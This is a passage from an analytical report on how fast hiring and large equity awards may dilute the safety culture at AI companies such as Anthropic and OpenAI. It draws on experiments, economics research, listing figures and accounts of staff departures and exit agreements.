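In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) ran an experiment with students to test whether a small group can keep its good habits as it grows. The students played a game about finishing a joint report. In each round, every player privately chose a number from 1 to 7, which stood for the time she put into her section. Each player earned 20 cents more for each step up in the *lowest* number anyone chose and paid 10 cents for each step up in her own number. If everyone chose 7, each earned 90 cents, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 30 cents. A player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 lost 30 cents.

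Nobody in this game gains by slacking while the others work hard. The only good reason to choose a low number is the fear that someone else will. In earlier experiments, this fear rarely kept pairs from choosing high numbers, and 86% of them were choosing 7 by the fifth round. But in all 14 groups of eight or more, at least one person was choosing 1 by then.

Weber first ran five sessions in which 12 people played together from the start, and the lowest choice fell to 1 in all five. In 12 other sessions, two people played with only each other for five or six rounds. Others then joined them, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew in advance, until there were 12. In nine of these sessions, the newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round. In the other three, they waited in another room and did not know what had happened.

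| How the group reached 12 people | Sessions | Lowest choice in the first round with all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Grew slowly, newcomers knew the history | 9 | 7, 7, 7, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 |
| Grew slowly, newcomers did not know the history | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |

Three of the nine informed groups reached full size with everybody still choosing 7, which no group that started with 12 people managed in any round. But slow growth did not always prevent decline. Three informed groups had collapsed by the time they reached full size, and another that reached full size at 4 soon fell to 1 as well. The three uninformed groups did worst. All were down to 1 by the time they had eight members, and in each, at least six of the ten newcomers chose less than 7 on their first turn.

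The experiment had few sessions. When Weber treated each session as a single observation, as is proper because players in a session influence one another, he found that a difference as large as the one between the informed groups and those that started at 12 would arise by chance a little under one time in ten. The collapses do seem connected with growth, since 24 of the 34 falls in the lowest choice came in rounds when somebody joined.

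Weber also describes four sessions in which a subject acted as manager and decided how fast the group should grow. All four managers grew it too quickly at first, and the lowest choice dropped. Two started again, grew the group more slowly, and reached 12 people with lowest choices of 6 and 7. The need to grow slowly was apparently not obvious to the managers beforehand, though their mistakes set them back only a few rounds of a game.

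In one session, the players came to expect the lowest choice to drop by one whenever the group grew, and several lowered their own choices in anticipation. Similarly, people in a company who assume that standards slip with every wave of hiring may relax their own before the new recruits have done anything wrong.

#### How far the result carries over

The experiment shows that a group can lose a good culture without any change in what its members want. Every player would have preferred everyone to choose 7, so in a sense the committed share was 100% throughout. But players stopped expecting others to act on that preference. Such expectations are part of a culture, and the model of the committed share leaves them out.

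It also suggests an inexpensive precaution, which is to show newcomers the group's history. Weber compares this to the training that companies give recruits. It seems to help because everyone knows that everyone else has seen the same history. A company could tell all its recruits, together, about particular occasions when it delayed a product and what it gave up by doing so. A list of values would probably help less, since the informed players in the experiment saw what people had actually done.

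In real safety decisions, unlike in Weber's groups, somebody usually gains from cutting corners. A manager who cuts corners to ship on time may get a bonus even if her colleagues are careful. Weber's groups also grew much more gradually than a booming start-up. A single newcomer never made up more than a third of a group, whereas two-thirds of the staff are new in a company that has just tripled in size.

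A later experiment gives some reason for optimism. *Efficient Large-Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation* used a similar game in which players could leave groups, groups could merge, and larger groups were potentially more rewarding. Large groups making the maximum effort prevailed in most of the communities. Small "seed groups" seemed to establish a norm of high effort, along with trust that nobody would panic over an occasional lapse, and the initial doubters eventually changed their minds. People who choose their group, as employees choose their employers, may be easier to convert than people assigned to one.

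### When a few people decide

The committed share counts a new recruit and the chief executive equally, although the chief executive has far more say over whether to release a product. An alternative is to weight people by their authority. In the earlier example, about 52% of the 5,300 staff were committed. Suppose 100 of them are leaders who together hold half of the authority in the company. The unweighted share is still 52%, but the weighted share depends heavily on how many of those leaders are committed.

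| Where the 100 leaders come from | Committed leaders | All staff | Weighted, leaders hold half the authority | Weighted, leaders hold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original team | 90% | 52% | 70% | 86% |
| The same mix as later hires | 50% | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| Outsiders hired for commercial experience | 20% | 52% | 36% | 23% |

Companies with identical staff surveys could therefore make very different decisions. Dilution is much less threatening while the original team fills the senior posts, and a company can promote from a group of 200 for a long time. But this protection depends on a few people. Replacing 70 committed leaders with uncommitted outsiders lowers the committed share of the whole staff by just over one percentage point, which few surveys would detect. If leaders hold 90% of the authority, the same change lowers the committed share weighted by authority by more than 60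 points.

Weighting by authority is also flawed, because leaders can only act on risks they hear about, often from people with almost no formal authority. With some precautions, as in Weber's game, a single careless person can undo everyone else's work. If each person with access to a secret has a 99% chance of handling it properly, the chance that all of them do is 89% for 12 people but only 13% for 200. For tasks like this, neither kind of average is much use, and limiting how many people have access helps more.

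The rule for making a decision can matter as much as who makes it. Suppose only 20% of staff are committed to safety, and the company picks five employees at random to review each release. If stopping a release takes three objections, there is about a 6% chance that the group includes enough committed staff to stop it. If one objection is enough, the chance is 67%. A company whose culture has been diluted could still be cautious under the second rule, at least until its leaders grew tired of the delays and changed the rule.

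## How equity pay changes who joins, who stays and what they want

In practice, commitment to safety depends partly on what it costs an employee, although the arithmetic of growth treats it as something a recruit either has or lacks. Someone who would gladly delay a product when the delay costs her nothing may reconsider when it costs her as much as a house. Large stock awards raise that cost for everyone who holds them, and they also affect who applies and who leaves.

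Suppose Ruth's company, where testers can stop a product from shipping, starts to pay its staff in shares. The shares bring in applicants who would never have considered the company for its salary (*attraction*). Two years later, Ruth thinks standards are slipping, but half her shares have yet to vest, so she stays (*retention*). After the company lists, she sells enough shares to live on and can afford to resign (*release*). Meanwhile, she now regularly checks the company's valuation, and a three-week review seems more expensive to her than it used to (*stake*).

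Equity can attract people to a company, keep them there or free them to leave, and the ASA model can account for all three effects. An equity stake also changes what people want while they stay in the same job. A model based on who joins and who leaves doesn't capture this, because the proportion of committed staff can fall in a year when nobody does either.

### Does high pay attract the wrong people?

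The economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak modelled workers who care about their employer's purpose in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). A worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that her project succeeds, and the effort costs her e²/2. If the project succeeds, the employer gains π and pays her a bonus b. If she believes in the employer's mission, success also gives her a satisfaction worth θ. She therefore chooses e = b + θ. The employer sets the bonus to maximize (π − b)(b + θ), which gives

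b = (π − θ) ÷ 2 and e = (π + θ) ÷ 2

provided that π is larger than θ and no rival is offering her a better deal. Suppose π is 0.8. A worker with no interest in the mission gets a bonus of 0.4 and makes an effort of 0.4. One for whom θ is 0.4 gets a bonus of only 0.2 and makes an effort of 0.6, so she works half as hard again for half the bonus. Believers and employers who share a mission do well to find each other, while everyone else goes where the bonuses are larger.

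On this reasoning, an employer with a mission can use modest pay to screen for people who care about it. This stops working when rivals bid for the same people and the employer has to match their offers. Every leading AI company is roughly in this position. The model also includes only one kind of effort, so a bonus never pulls a worker away from the mission. It can therefore explain who is drawn to the employer, but not how holding equity affects them.

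#### Three experiments that disagree

In 2011 Mexico's government was recruiting community development agents for some of its poorest municipalities. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, randomly assigned 106 recruitment sites to advertise a monthly wage of either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos. The higher wage attracted people with higher IQ scores and better-paid previous jobs. They were no less motivated to serve the public, as measured by a standard questionnaire, and if anything slightly more so. The higher wage also raised the acceptance rate for job offers from about 43% to 58%.

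In *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019), Erika Deserranno studied how advertised pay affected who applied to be a health promoter for the charity BRAC, a new job in the roughly 300 Ugandan villages she studied. The real terms were the same everywhere, but recruiters quoted either the lowest, the average or the highest amount that a promoter might expect to earn. The higher figures drew more applicants but discouraged the most public-spirited people, because villagers took good pay as a sign that the job would do less for the community. This hurt BRAC, since the most socially motivated promoters stayed longer and did better work.

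*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera, Davenport and Lee, 2020) reports an experiment in Zambia, where the government was creating a new post for community health workers. Recruitment posters emphasized career prospects in some of 48 districts and service to the community in the others. Everyone hired got the same job on the same terms. The career posters attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average, but the difference came only from the weaker candidates, whom the selection panels mostly turned down. Recruits in the career-poster districts were just as public-spirited as those elsewhere, and more able. They made 29% more household visits, and the proportion of underweight children in their areas was 25% lower.

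The three studies differ in country, job and type of reward, so any explanation of their disagreement is partly guesswork. One likely reason is that applicants learned different things from the pay. The Ugandan villagers knew little about the job and used the pay as a clue to its purpose. Another likely reason is that the better offers attracted different people. Higher pay dilutes motivation only if the people it adds care less than those who would have applied anyway, and in Mexico they didn't. The Zambian result also depended on selection, since panels that picked applicants at random would have hired less public-spirited staff. Measurement may matter too, because applicants can flatter themselves in a questionnaire like the Mexican one, whereas Deserranno observed how much people gave away.

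#### From village health workers to AI engineers

A wage difference of a third is tiny compared with the sums at leading AI companies, and none of these employers paid in shares. The Zambian study is the most encouraging, because a famous company has many applicants to choose from. But the study's panels mainly had to recognize talent, and the less public-spirited applicants happened to be the less talented ones. An AI company can't count on that, because some brilliant engineers are indifferent to safety. Even with a fairly accurate interview, it will hire mostly uncommitted people if nearly all its applicants are uncommitted.

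The signal Deserranno found should be weaker at a company whose mission is well known, but it may strengthen as the company becomes known for making its staff rich. Anthropic's leaders seem aware of the problem, since the company asks candidates how they would feel if a safety decision made its stock worthless, according to Fortune (2026).

Shares also attract different people at different times. In a start-up's first years, its stock is more a gamble than pay. Hsu, Hietaniemi and Hsu (2026), in *Towards a Strategic Research Agenda on Startup Labor Markets*, argue that uncertainty at this stage narrows the pool of recruits to people who tolerate risk and want to learn. Savings also help, because they let someone accept low or unpredictable pay. Once the company has found a market for its product, the job is less risky and the pool widens. An engineer who joined Anthropic in 2021 for shares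 that might easily have become worthless probably had some other reason to join, whereas someone offered shares in a listed company can see what they are worth and join for the money alone.

### Why people stay, and when they go

An ordinary employee who works harder barely changes the value of their own shares. The average award at Anthropic is about 0.003% of the company, so extra work that adds $1 million to the company's value earns the employee about $31. The incentive to work harder therefore does little to explain why so many companies give options to everyone.

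In *Why do some firms give stock options to all employees?*, Paul Oyer and Scott Schaefer (2005) used data on grants to middle managers to compare three explanations. They rejected the idea that firms grant options to make staff work harder, because the incentive is too small to justify the risk it puts on employees. The other two explanations fitted the data. Options help to sort recruits, because they appeal most to people who are optimistic about the company. They also help to retain staff, partly because they gain value when the industry is booming, which is when rivals are most likely to make offers.

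In AI, sorting by optimism may bring in some very worried people, because someone who expects AI to become enormously powerful has reason both to fear it and to want shares in a company that makes it. Equity should appeal less to people who think the company ought to stop, or that governments will make it stop. The staff could then be people who take the danger seriously but expect development to continue.

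Equity also retains staff only for a time. Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018) found in *The Option to Quit* that staff turnover fell after companies made large option grants to employees at all levels, but in the third year it rose by as much as it had fallen before then. The options had delayed departures without preventing them. Companies can respond by making new grants each year, but even a delay affects culture, because it keeps people at work who have already decided they don't want to be there, whether because safety bores them or because they think the company neglects it.

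#### What happens after a listing

Companies that go public differ from those that stay private, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) compares US companies that went public with others that filed to do so and then withdrew. Companies often withdraw because the stock market falls in the weeks after they file. Bernstein used these movements in the Nasdaq as a source of near-random variation in whether companies went public, since two bad months in the market shouldn't otherwise affect a company's research years later.

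Companies that went public produced about as many patents as those that stayed private, but the quality of their own inventions, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by roughly 40%. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The companies also hired new inventors and bought inventions from outside. Going public can therefore change who does the important work while the total amount looks much the same.

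Bernstein's results don't show that people left because they had become rich, since a listing also exposes managers to impatient shareholders. The damage was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and could presumably resist shareholders better. *Going Entrepreneurial?* (2017), by Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie, gives more direct evidence that new wealth frees people to leave. They used US Census data and found that a successful listing made employees more likely to leave for start-ups but no more likely to leave for established companies. If staff had left only because they disliked their employer, both kinds of departure should have risen. The researchers think newly wealthy employees were better able to take the risk of a start-up.

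At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% of the votes should protect managers from shareholders better than at most companies in Bernstein's sample. But its employees also stand to make far more money, especially the early hires, who are the most likely to have learned the company's habits from its founders. So once employees can sell their shares, the people who know the founding culture best could be the first to leave. Li and colleagues found that employee reviews stayed stable around listings, which is somewhat reassuring, but very few of those listings can have made a typical employee a multimillionaire.

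### What Anthropic's staff stand to lose

The estimate that Anthropic's employees hold $232 billion is based on two share counts from the final prospectus, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Outstanding options covered 1.774 billion shares, and restricted stock units (promises of shares that employees receive as they complete their service) covered another 1.027 billion. The estimate values all of these shares at the $83 offering price.

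This total is less certain than it looks. Employees must pay an average of $2.91 a share to exercise their options, about $5.2 billion in all, and they will owe tax. The stock units, worth $85 billion, were still unearned on the day of the listing. The calculation also leaves out any shares that staff already owned outright, which would raise the total. Larger figures in the press mostly include the founders. Fore (2026) reports $433 billion in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.*, using the first day's closing price of $97.17 and including the seven founders' stakes. That figure fits the prospectus well. The article's later figure of about $350 billion does not, because a fall in the share price to $88 would have reduced the total only to about $390 billion.

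If a safety decision, such as holding back a model for another three months of tests, cut the share price by 10%, an employee with the average holding of about $44 million would lose about $4.4 million before tax. Someone on a salary of $400,000 would take eleven years to earn that much.

#### The typical employee

The prospectus doesn't disclose how the awards are divided, but the investment firm Hill estimates that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and about 600 of them more than $100 million (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). Since 2,800 is slightly over half of the 5,300 employees, the median holding must be close to $10 million, less than a quarter of the mean. If a colleague's caution lowered the share price by 10%, the median employee would still lose about $1 million.

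The gap between mean and median comes mostly from when people joined. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026), so more than four-fifths of its staff have arrived since. Options make up over 60% of the pool. Companies normally set an option's exercise price at the estimated value of a share on the day of the grant, so an average exercise price of $2.91 means that most of the options date from when shares were worth a small fraction of $83. By the listing, $1 million of stock granted at the February 2026 valuation of $350 billion would have grown to about $4 million, and the same amount granted at the March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion would have grown to about $24 million (ignoring new shares issued since).

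#### When they can sell

Press accounts of the lock-up agree with each other. The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO* describes people hired in 2023 who could sell up to $25 million of a $250 million holding on the first day, which matches the 10% limit that Fore reported. For most holders, the lock-up lasts up to 180 days from the November 18 prospectus, until mid-May 2027, according to Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. It could end sooner, after first-quarter results. The founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, though they can sell part of their holdings after about half that time.

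These terms give the stake its strongest influence on staff in the first months after the listing, when they can see the price every day and can sell only a little. That influence should weaken as they sell, since someone who has put half her money into an index fund loses half as much when the company delays a model. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether people would leave. Those who want to sell before leaving have reason to wait until spring. Employees also have an average of $16 million in unearned stock units, so if these vest evenly over three years, each further month at the company is worth about $450,000.

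Some staff could sell shares for cash well before the listing. The earlier tender offer was open to current and former employees with at least a year's service, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*.

### How a stake can change minds

Few employees can stop a release alone or move the share price by working harder. A purely self-interested engineer might ignore her shares when giving an opinion about safety, because that opinion probably won't decide the matter. If equity affects these opinions, it presumably does so less through calculation than by changing what people notice, hope for and find convincing.

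An experiment in Israel suggests that owning financial assets can change what people want. In *Valuing Peace*, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo (2019) studied about 1,300 voters. They gave Israeli or Palestinian financial assets to a randomly chosen group and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks before the 2015 election, without sending them any political messages. These voters became several percentage points more likely to support parties that favoured the peace process, even though their holdings were far too small for the election result to make them richer. They seem to have become more aware of what conflict costs the economy.

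In this case owning assets made people more cautious, which suggests a benefit of equity pay. A scandal or accident would hurt the share price, so staff who own shares have a reason to prevent one. But an owner can lose no more than her shares are worth, however much an accident harms other people. Suppose that delaying a model would certainly cut the share price by 10%, while releasing it carries a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys the company. The delay would cost the average Anthropic employee $4.4 million, and the release would cost her an expected $440,000. She has other reasons to care about a disaster, but on financial grounds alone she should favour the release unless the chance of ruin is above 10%.

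Some evidence links equity pay to safety, though it concerns chief executives. *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found that companies that paid their chief executive more in stock options had more product recalls. The link was weaker when the chief executive was a founder. Reckless companies may choose to pay in options, so this doesn't prove that the options caused the recalls. The usual explanation is that an option holder gains if the share price rises but loses nothing further once it falls below the exercise price. This hardly applies at Anthropic, where the average option would stay valuable even if the shares lost 90% of their value, so its staff are in nearly the same position as ordinary shareholders and have plenty to lose from bad news.

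Investors may also punish caution less than staff fear. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that safeguards against the theft of its models had delayed frontier training by more than a month, and warned that safety measures could slow its growth, EconoTimes reported. Buyers still paid $83 a share, above the marketed range of $70 to $78. Canelakes notes that the shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading, so employees will have to get used to losing millions on paper without a clear cause. They may find it harder to forgive a fall that everyone can trace to one team's objection.

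Anthropic also gives employees other than the founders a formal say through a special class of stock, which carries votes on certain limited matters but no claim on profits. Employees could help the founders overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as Mowshowitz notes. The designers of this arrangement may have seen employees as guardians of the mission. But if the trustees wanted to hold back a profitable model, employees would have a lot of money at risk, while the trustees would have none.

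### Giving the shares away

Many of Anthropic's shareholders have promised to give much of their stock to charity. The seven founders have pledged 80% of theirs, worth $112 billion at the offering price. About half the staff take part in a donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each a newer employee pledges. Canelakes cites a *TechCrunch* estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion. For the match to be that large, longer-serving staff must have pledged roughly two-thirds of the employees' total.

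These promises leave most of the personal stake in place. The $23 billion that employees have promised is less than a tenth of the value of their awards at the same share price. The founders have promised far more, but their pledges aren't legally binding, and the prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. A founder who honours the pledge in full will keep about $4 billion, so they would still lose $400 million if the share price fell by 10%.

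A pledge can also turn a selfish reason to want a high share price into a generous one. Suppose an employee pledges $5 million in stock and the company matches it three to one, so her chosen charities will get $20 million. If the shares fall by 10%, the charities lose $2 million, whereas she would have lost only $500,000 by keeping the stock. If she has chosen well, that $2 million might have saved several hundred lives. She could find it quite easy to accept a delay that would make her poorer, but much harder to accept one that she thinks will lead to deaths in poor countries.

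The value of the company's own giving also depends on its share price. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, which *TechCrunch* reported to be the offering price. The first addition would come at about $124.50 a share and be worth some $42 billion. The fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match together came to about $156 billion when the shares stood near $95, so a 10% fall would have cost charities over $15 billion.

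Equity pay could also influence people outside the company. Pollard found charities preparing for large gifts from Anthropic's employees, and some observers expect groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each donation, to benefit most. The movement also funds AI safety work, including work by people who might otherwise criticize Anthropic. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally, but the nonprofit will still have more to spend if Anthropic's shares do well.

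Pledges are a better sign of what people valued when they made them. Someone who promises half her fortune to strangers probably cares about more than money, and a company full of such people may well be more willing than most to accept a loss for safety's sake. But they would still have a conflict of interest unless they sold their shares early and gave away the cash, which the lock-up prevents most of them from doing for now.

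### Enough money to object

Wealth can also protect a safety culture. An employee with $5 million can tell her manager that a model isn't ready without worrying about her mortgage, and her threat to resign is more believable. Wealth therefore strengthens what Hirschman called voice, but it also makes exit easier, and someone who has objected twice without success may prefer to leave.

This protection depends on the company being unable to take the money back. OpenAI's exit agreements showed that a company can threaten to take even vested equity from people who want to speak. Kelsey Piper's Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* reported in May 2024 that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, risked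 losing their vested equity.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, had resigned that April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as its systems became more powerful. He refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The *New York Times* put its value at around $1.7 million. His case shows that some people are willing to give up as much as the company was asking of them in order to speak freely, but most people in his position had signed.

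The chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. Piper then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel former employees' equity or keep them out of tender offers. Within days the company told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit papers, so Kokotajlo could keep his. It also released them from the promise not to criticize it, except where the promise was mutual, and dropped that promise from its standard papers.

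In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies not to punish people who raise concerns about risk. In July, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators. That month, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of his company's severance agreements had also included promises not to criticize it. He wrote that Anthropic was removing these promises and had never tied them to vested equity.

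Altman's statement that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity may be true, but it doesn't show that the clause was harmless. If the threat kept former employees quiet, OpenAI had no need to carry it out. Nobody knows how many kept quiet because of it, or what they would have told the public.

The threat was especially strong because OpenAI was private. Its former employees could sell their equity only in sales that the company organized, so it could have left them with valuable shares they couldn't sell. A listing removes that control, because once the lock-up ends, a former Anthropic employee can sell her vested shares through any broker, whatever she says about the company. Current employees with unvested stock will still have to consider what they would lose by leaving.

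## OpenAI and Anthropic: safety-minded founders, hiring and exits

OpenAI and Anthropic both began as small groups of people who worried about what AI might do, and each now employs thousands. Their histories are hard to separate because all seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and Anthropic later hired several people who had left OpenAI over safety.

### OpenAI's early years

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with eleven founders, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote in their announcement, *Introducing OpenAI*, that they wanted to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to make money. They thought human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it wrongly. They also wanted a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. The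 founders therefore hoped to be careful and to lead the field, and people could join for either reason.

In 2018 OpenAI published a charter in which it promised to stop competing with another careful project, and to help it, if that project came close to building human-level AI first. The journalist Karen Hao reported in *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world* (2020) that pay depended partly on how well employees had absorbed the charter. Junior staff had to understand it, while the most senior had to hold their colleagues to it. In its public interview guide, OpenAI also asks for alignment with its mission, but this is a much vaguer test than asking what a candidate would give up.

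OpenAI was sometimes cautious in its early years. In February 2019 it withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, because people might misuse it. It released that version that November. By contrast, Helen Toner, a director when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, said the board learned of the release from Twitter.

OpenAI had changed its structure by the time it released ChatGPT. Donors had pledged $1 billion but gave only about $130 million, far too little to train large models. In March 2019, when it had around 100 staff, OpenAI set up a company that could take investment and give employees a financial stake. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit, whose board stayed in control. The charter still contained the founders' aims, but staff could now become rich if a product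 succeeded.

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, worked on safety and rose to vice-president of research. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with six colleagues. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, writes that their concerns included too much emphasis on commercial products. Former employees told Nolan that the group also didn't trust OpenAI's leaders to control such a powerful technology, and some added that Amodei and Altman had clashed personally. Amodei later recommended what Hirschman calls exit over voice, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

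### The November 2023 letter

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned in less than a week.

When Altman was dismissed, OpenAI had a tender offer pending that valued it at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year. His dismissal put the offer in doubt. By Pasricha's count, OpenAI's staff had more than doubled within a year, so most of the employees awaiting the outcome had joined in that time. This looks like a founding culture giving way to new staff and money.

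But the letter is a poor measure of how many employees would have put safety first. The directors had barely explained their decision, and an employee who cared deeply about safety could reasonably have feared that OpenAI's research would end up inside Microsoft, with no non-profit board above it. Refusing to sign was also hard once most colleagues had signed. Even Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed.

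It is unclear whether Altman's dismissal was a dispute about safety. In its March 2024 summary of a law firm's review, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had lost their board seats, wrote in *The Economist* that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and internal safety procedures. OpenAI did not publish the full review, so outsiders can't check which account is closer to the truth.

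The most revealing part of the letter is probably its accusation that the directors said letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". On a strict reading, the charter supports the directors, since it commits OpenAI to humanity's benefit rather than to its own survival. Yet nearly all the staff signed the letter, which presented the idea as outrageous.

### The safety departures of 2024

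In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. So OpenAI still had people who worried about safety after the exits of 2020. Ten months later the team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that there was a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it.

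In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo told *Fortune* that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of human-level AI and only about 16 were left. He thought people had given up individually rather than left as an organized group. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest systems. In October it disbanded another team, which had advised the company on its readiness for human-level AI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left at the same time.

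If Kokotajlo's count is right, nearly half of this group left within months. Staff in general left more slowly. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers through online profiles, estimated in its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) that 67% of OpenAI's recruits were still there after two years. The comparison is rough because the first figure comes from one former employee and covers only 30 people at an especially bad time. But the group's faster departures fit Hirschman's account of who leaves first, and they came in a burst, as we might expect in a dispute over safety.

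Some of them went to Anthropic. Leike joined within weeks, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, followed in August. Schulman said he wanted to concentrate on *alignment*, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He left Anthropic after about six months, so sharing a company's purpose doesn't guarantee that someone will stay.

### OpenAI in 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024 only three of OpenAI's eleven founders still worked there: Altman, Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation and dropped the cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called a foundation, kept control and about a quarter of the shares. According to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. Even if all of the roughly 100 people who worked there in March 2019 had stayed,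 they would have made up only about 2% of the staff in March 2026.

In February 2026 the newsletter *Platformer* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team, a group of six or seven people who explained the company's purpose to staff and the public. OpenAI called this a routine reorganization and made the team's leader its "chief futurist". The same month, the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned over the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT and explained why in the *New York Times*.

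Also in February, however, OpenAI hired someone from Anthropic as its new head of preparedness, who is responsible for anticipating severe risks. A company whose safety staff keep leaving can still recruit others, particularly if it offers them authority. But the new staff won't have seen how the company used to make decisions, and they will have joined knowing why their predecessors resigned.

### Anthropic's founders and first employees

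Anthropic's founders began with a much narrower purpose. They had an AI safety team before they had a product, Nolan reports, and most early employees came from the AI safety community. Many had also been involved in effective altruism. Amodei told Kahn that at first the founders had no idea how or when the company would make money. These conditions were close to ideal for the attraction-selection-attrition cycle, since the company was known for little besides its concern about AI safety and its stock was a gamble.

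Their first important decision was cautious. Anthropic had finished training an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but did not release it, because it wanted to do more safety tests and was reluctant to set off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took most of the consumer market. Anthropic released Claude the following March. The founders' priorities clearly put the company at a disadvantage in those months, though it had few staff or investors to object.

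#### How many people work there

Anthropic's early headcount limits how many of today's employees can have learned the culture in those years, but published figures conflict. Kahn reports fewer than 200 employees in late 2023, whereas Pasricha found 300 at about the same time. They may have counted in different months or counted different people.

The figures for Anthropic's staff in 2026 are further apart. In June, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gave 2,500, while *Anthropic hits $965B valuation in 5 years, $9.4M revenue per employee* (ontargetish) gave about 5,000. In late August, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) still gave "more than 2,500". The smaller number probably comes from Amodei, who told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February that "it's 2,500 people" (Business Chief, *Dario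 Amodei*). Quiroz-Gutierrez's article was an updated version of one from February, and Fore's seems to have repeated the figure.

Revenue per employee can be used to check the headcount. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the twelve months to September. A headcount of 2,500 would imply $16.5 billion for the year, less than the $16.8 billion Mowshowitz says Anthropic took in during the third quarter alone. A headcount of 5,300 would imply about $35 billion, which is plausible for a business growing this quickly.

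| Date | Staff at Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Fewer than 200, or 300 | Kahn; Pasricha |
| End of 2024 | Fewer than 1,000 | IANS |
| December 2025 | About 2,300 | Kahn |
| February 2026 | 2,500 | Amodei, in Business Chief |
| November 2026 | 5,300 | NPR |

By Kahn's figure, people who joined before the end of 2023 made up at most about 4% of the staff when the company listed, or 6% by Pasricha's. The real share must be lower, because some of them have left. At least 3,000 of the 5,300 employees, or 57%, had been there for less than a year at that point. In the model of the committed share, a company growing this fast soon comes to resemble its recent hires, unless its existing staff shape them.

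The recruits also do different work. In late 2025 Anthropic was hiring what Kahn calls "an army" of salespeople, customer support engineers and marketing professionals, and opening offices from Paris to Bengaluru. By August 2026 it had more than 500 vacancies, according to Fore, with about 90 in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. Occupation explains much of why people choose one employer over another, so salespeople are less likely than early safety researchers to have joined because of the company's safety concerns. They may still share those concerns, and they rarely decide whether to release a model.

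### Anthropic's culture interview

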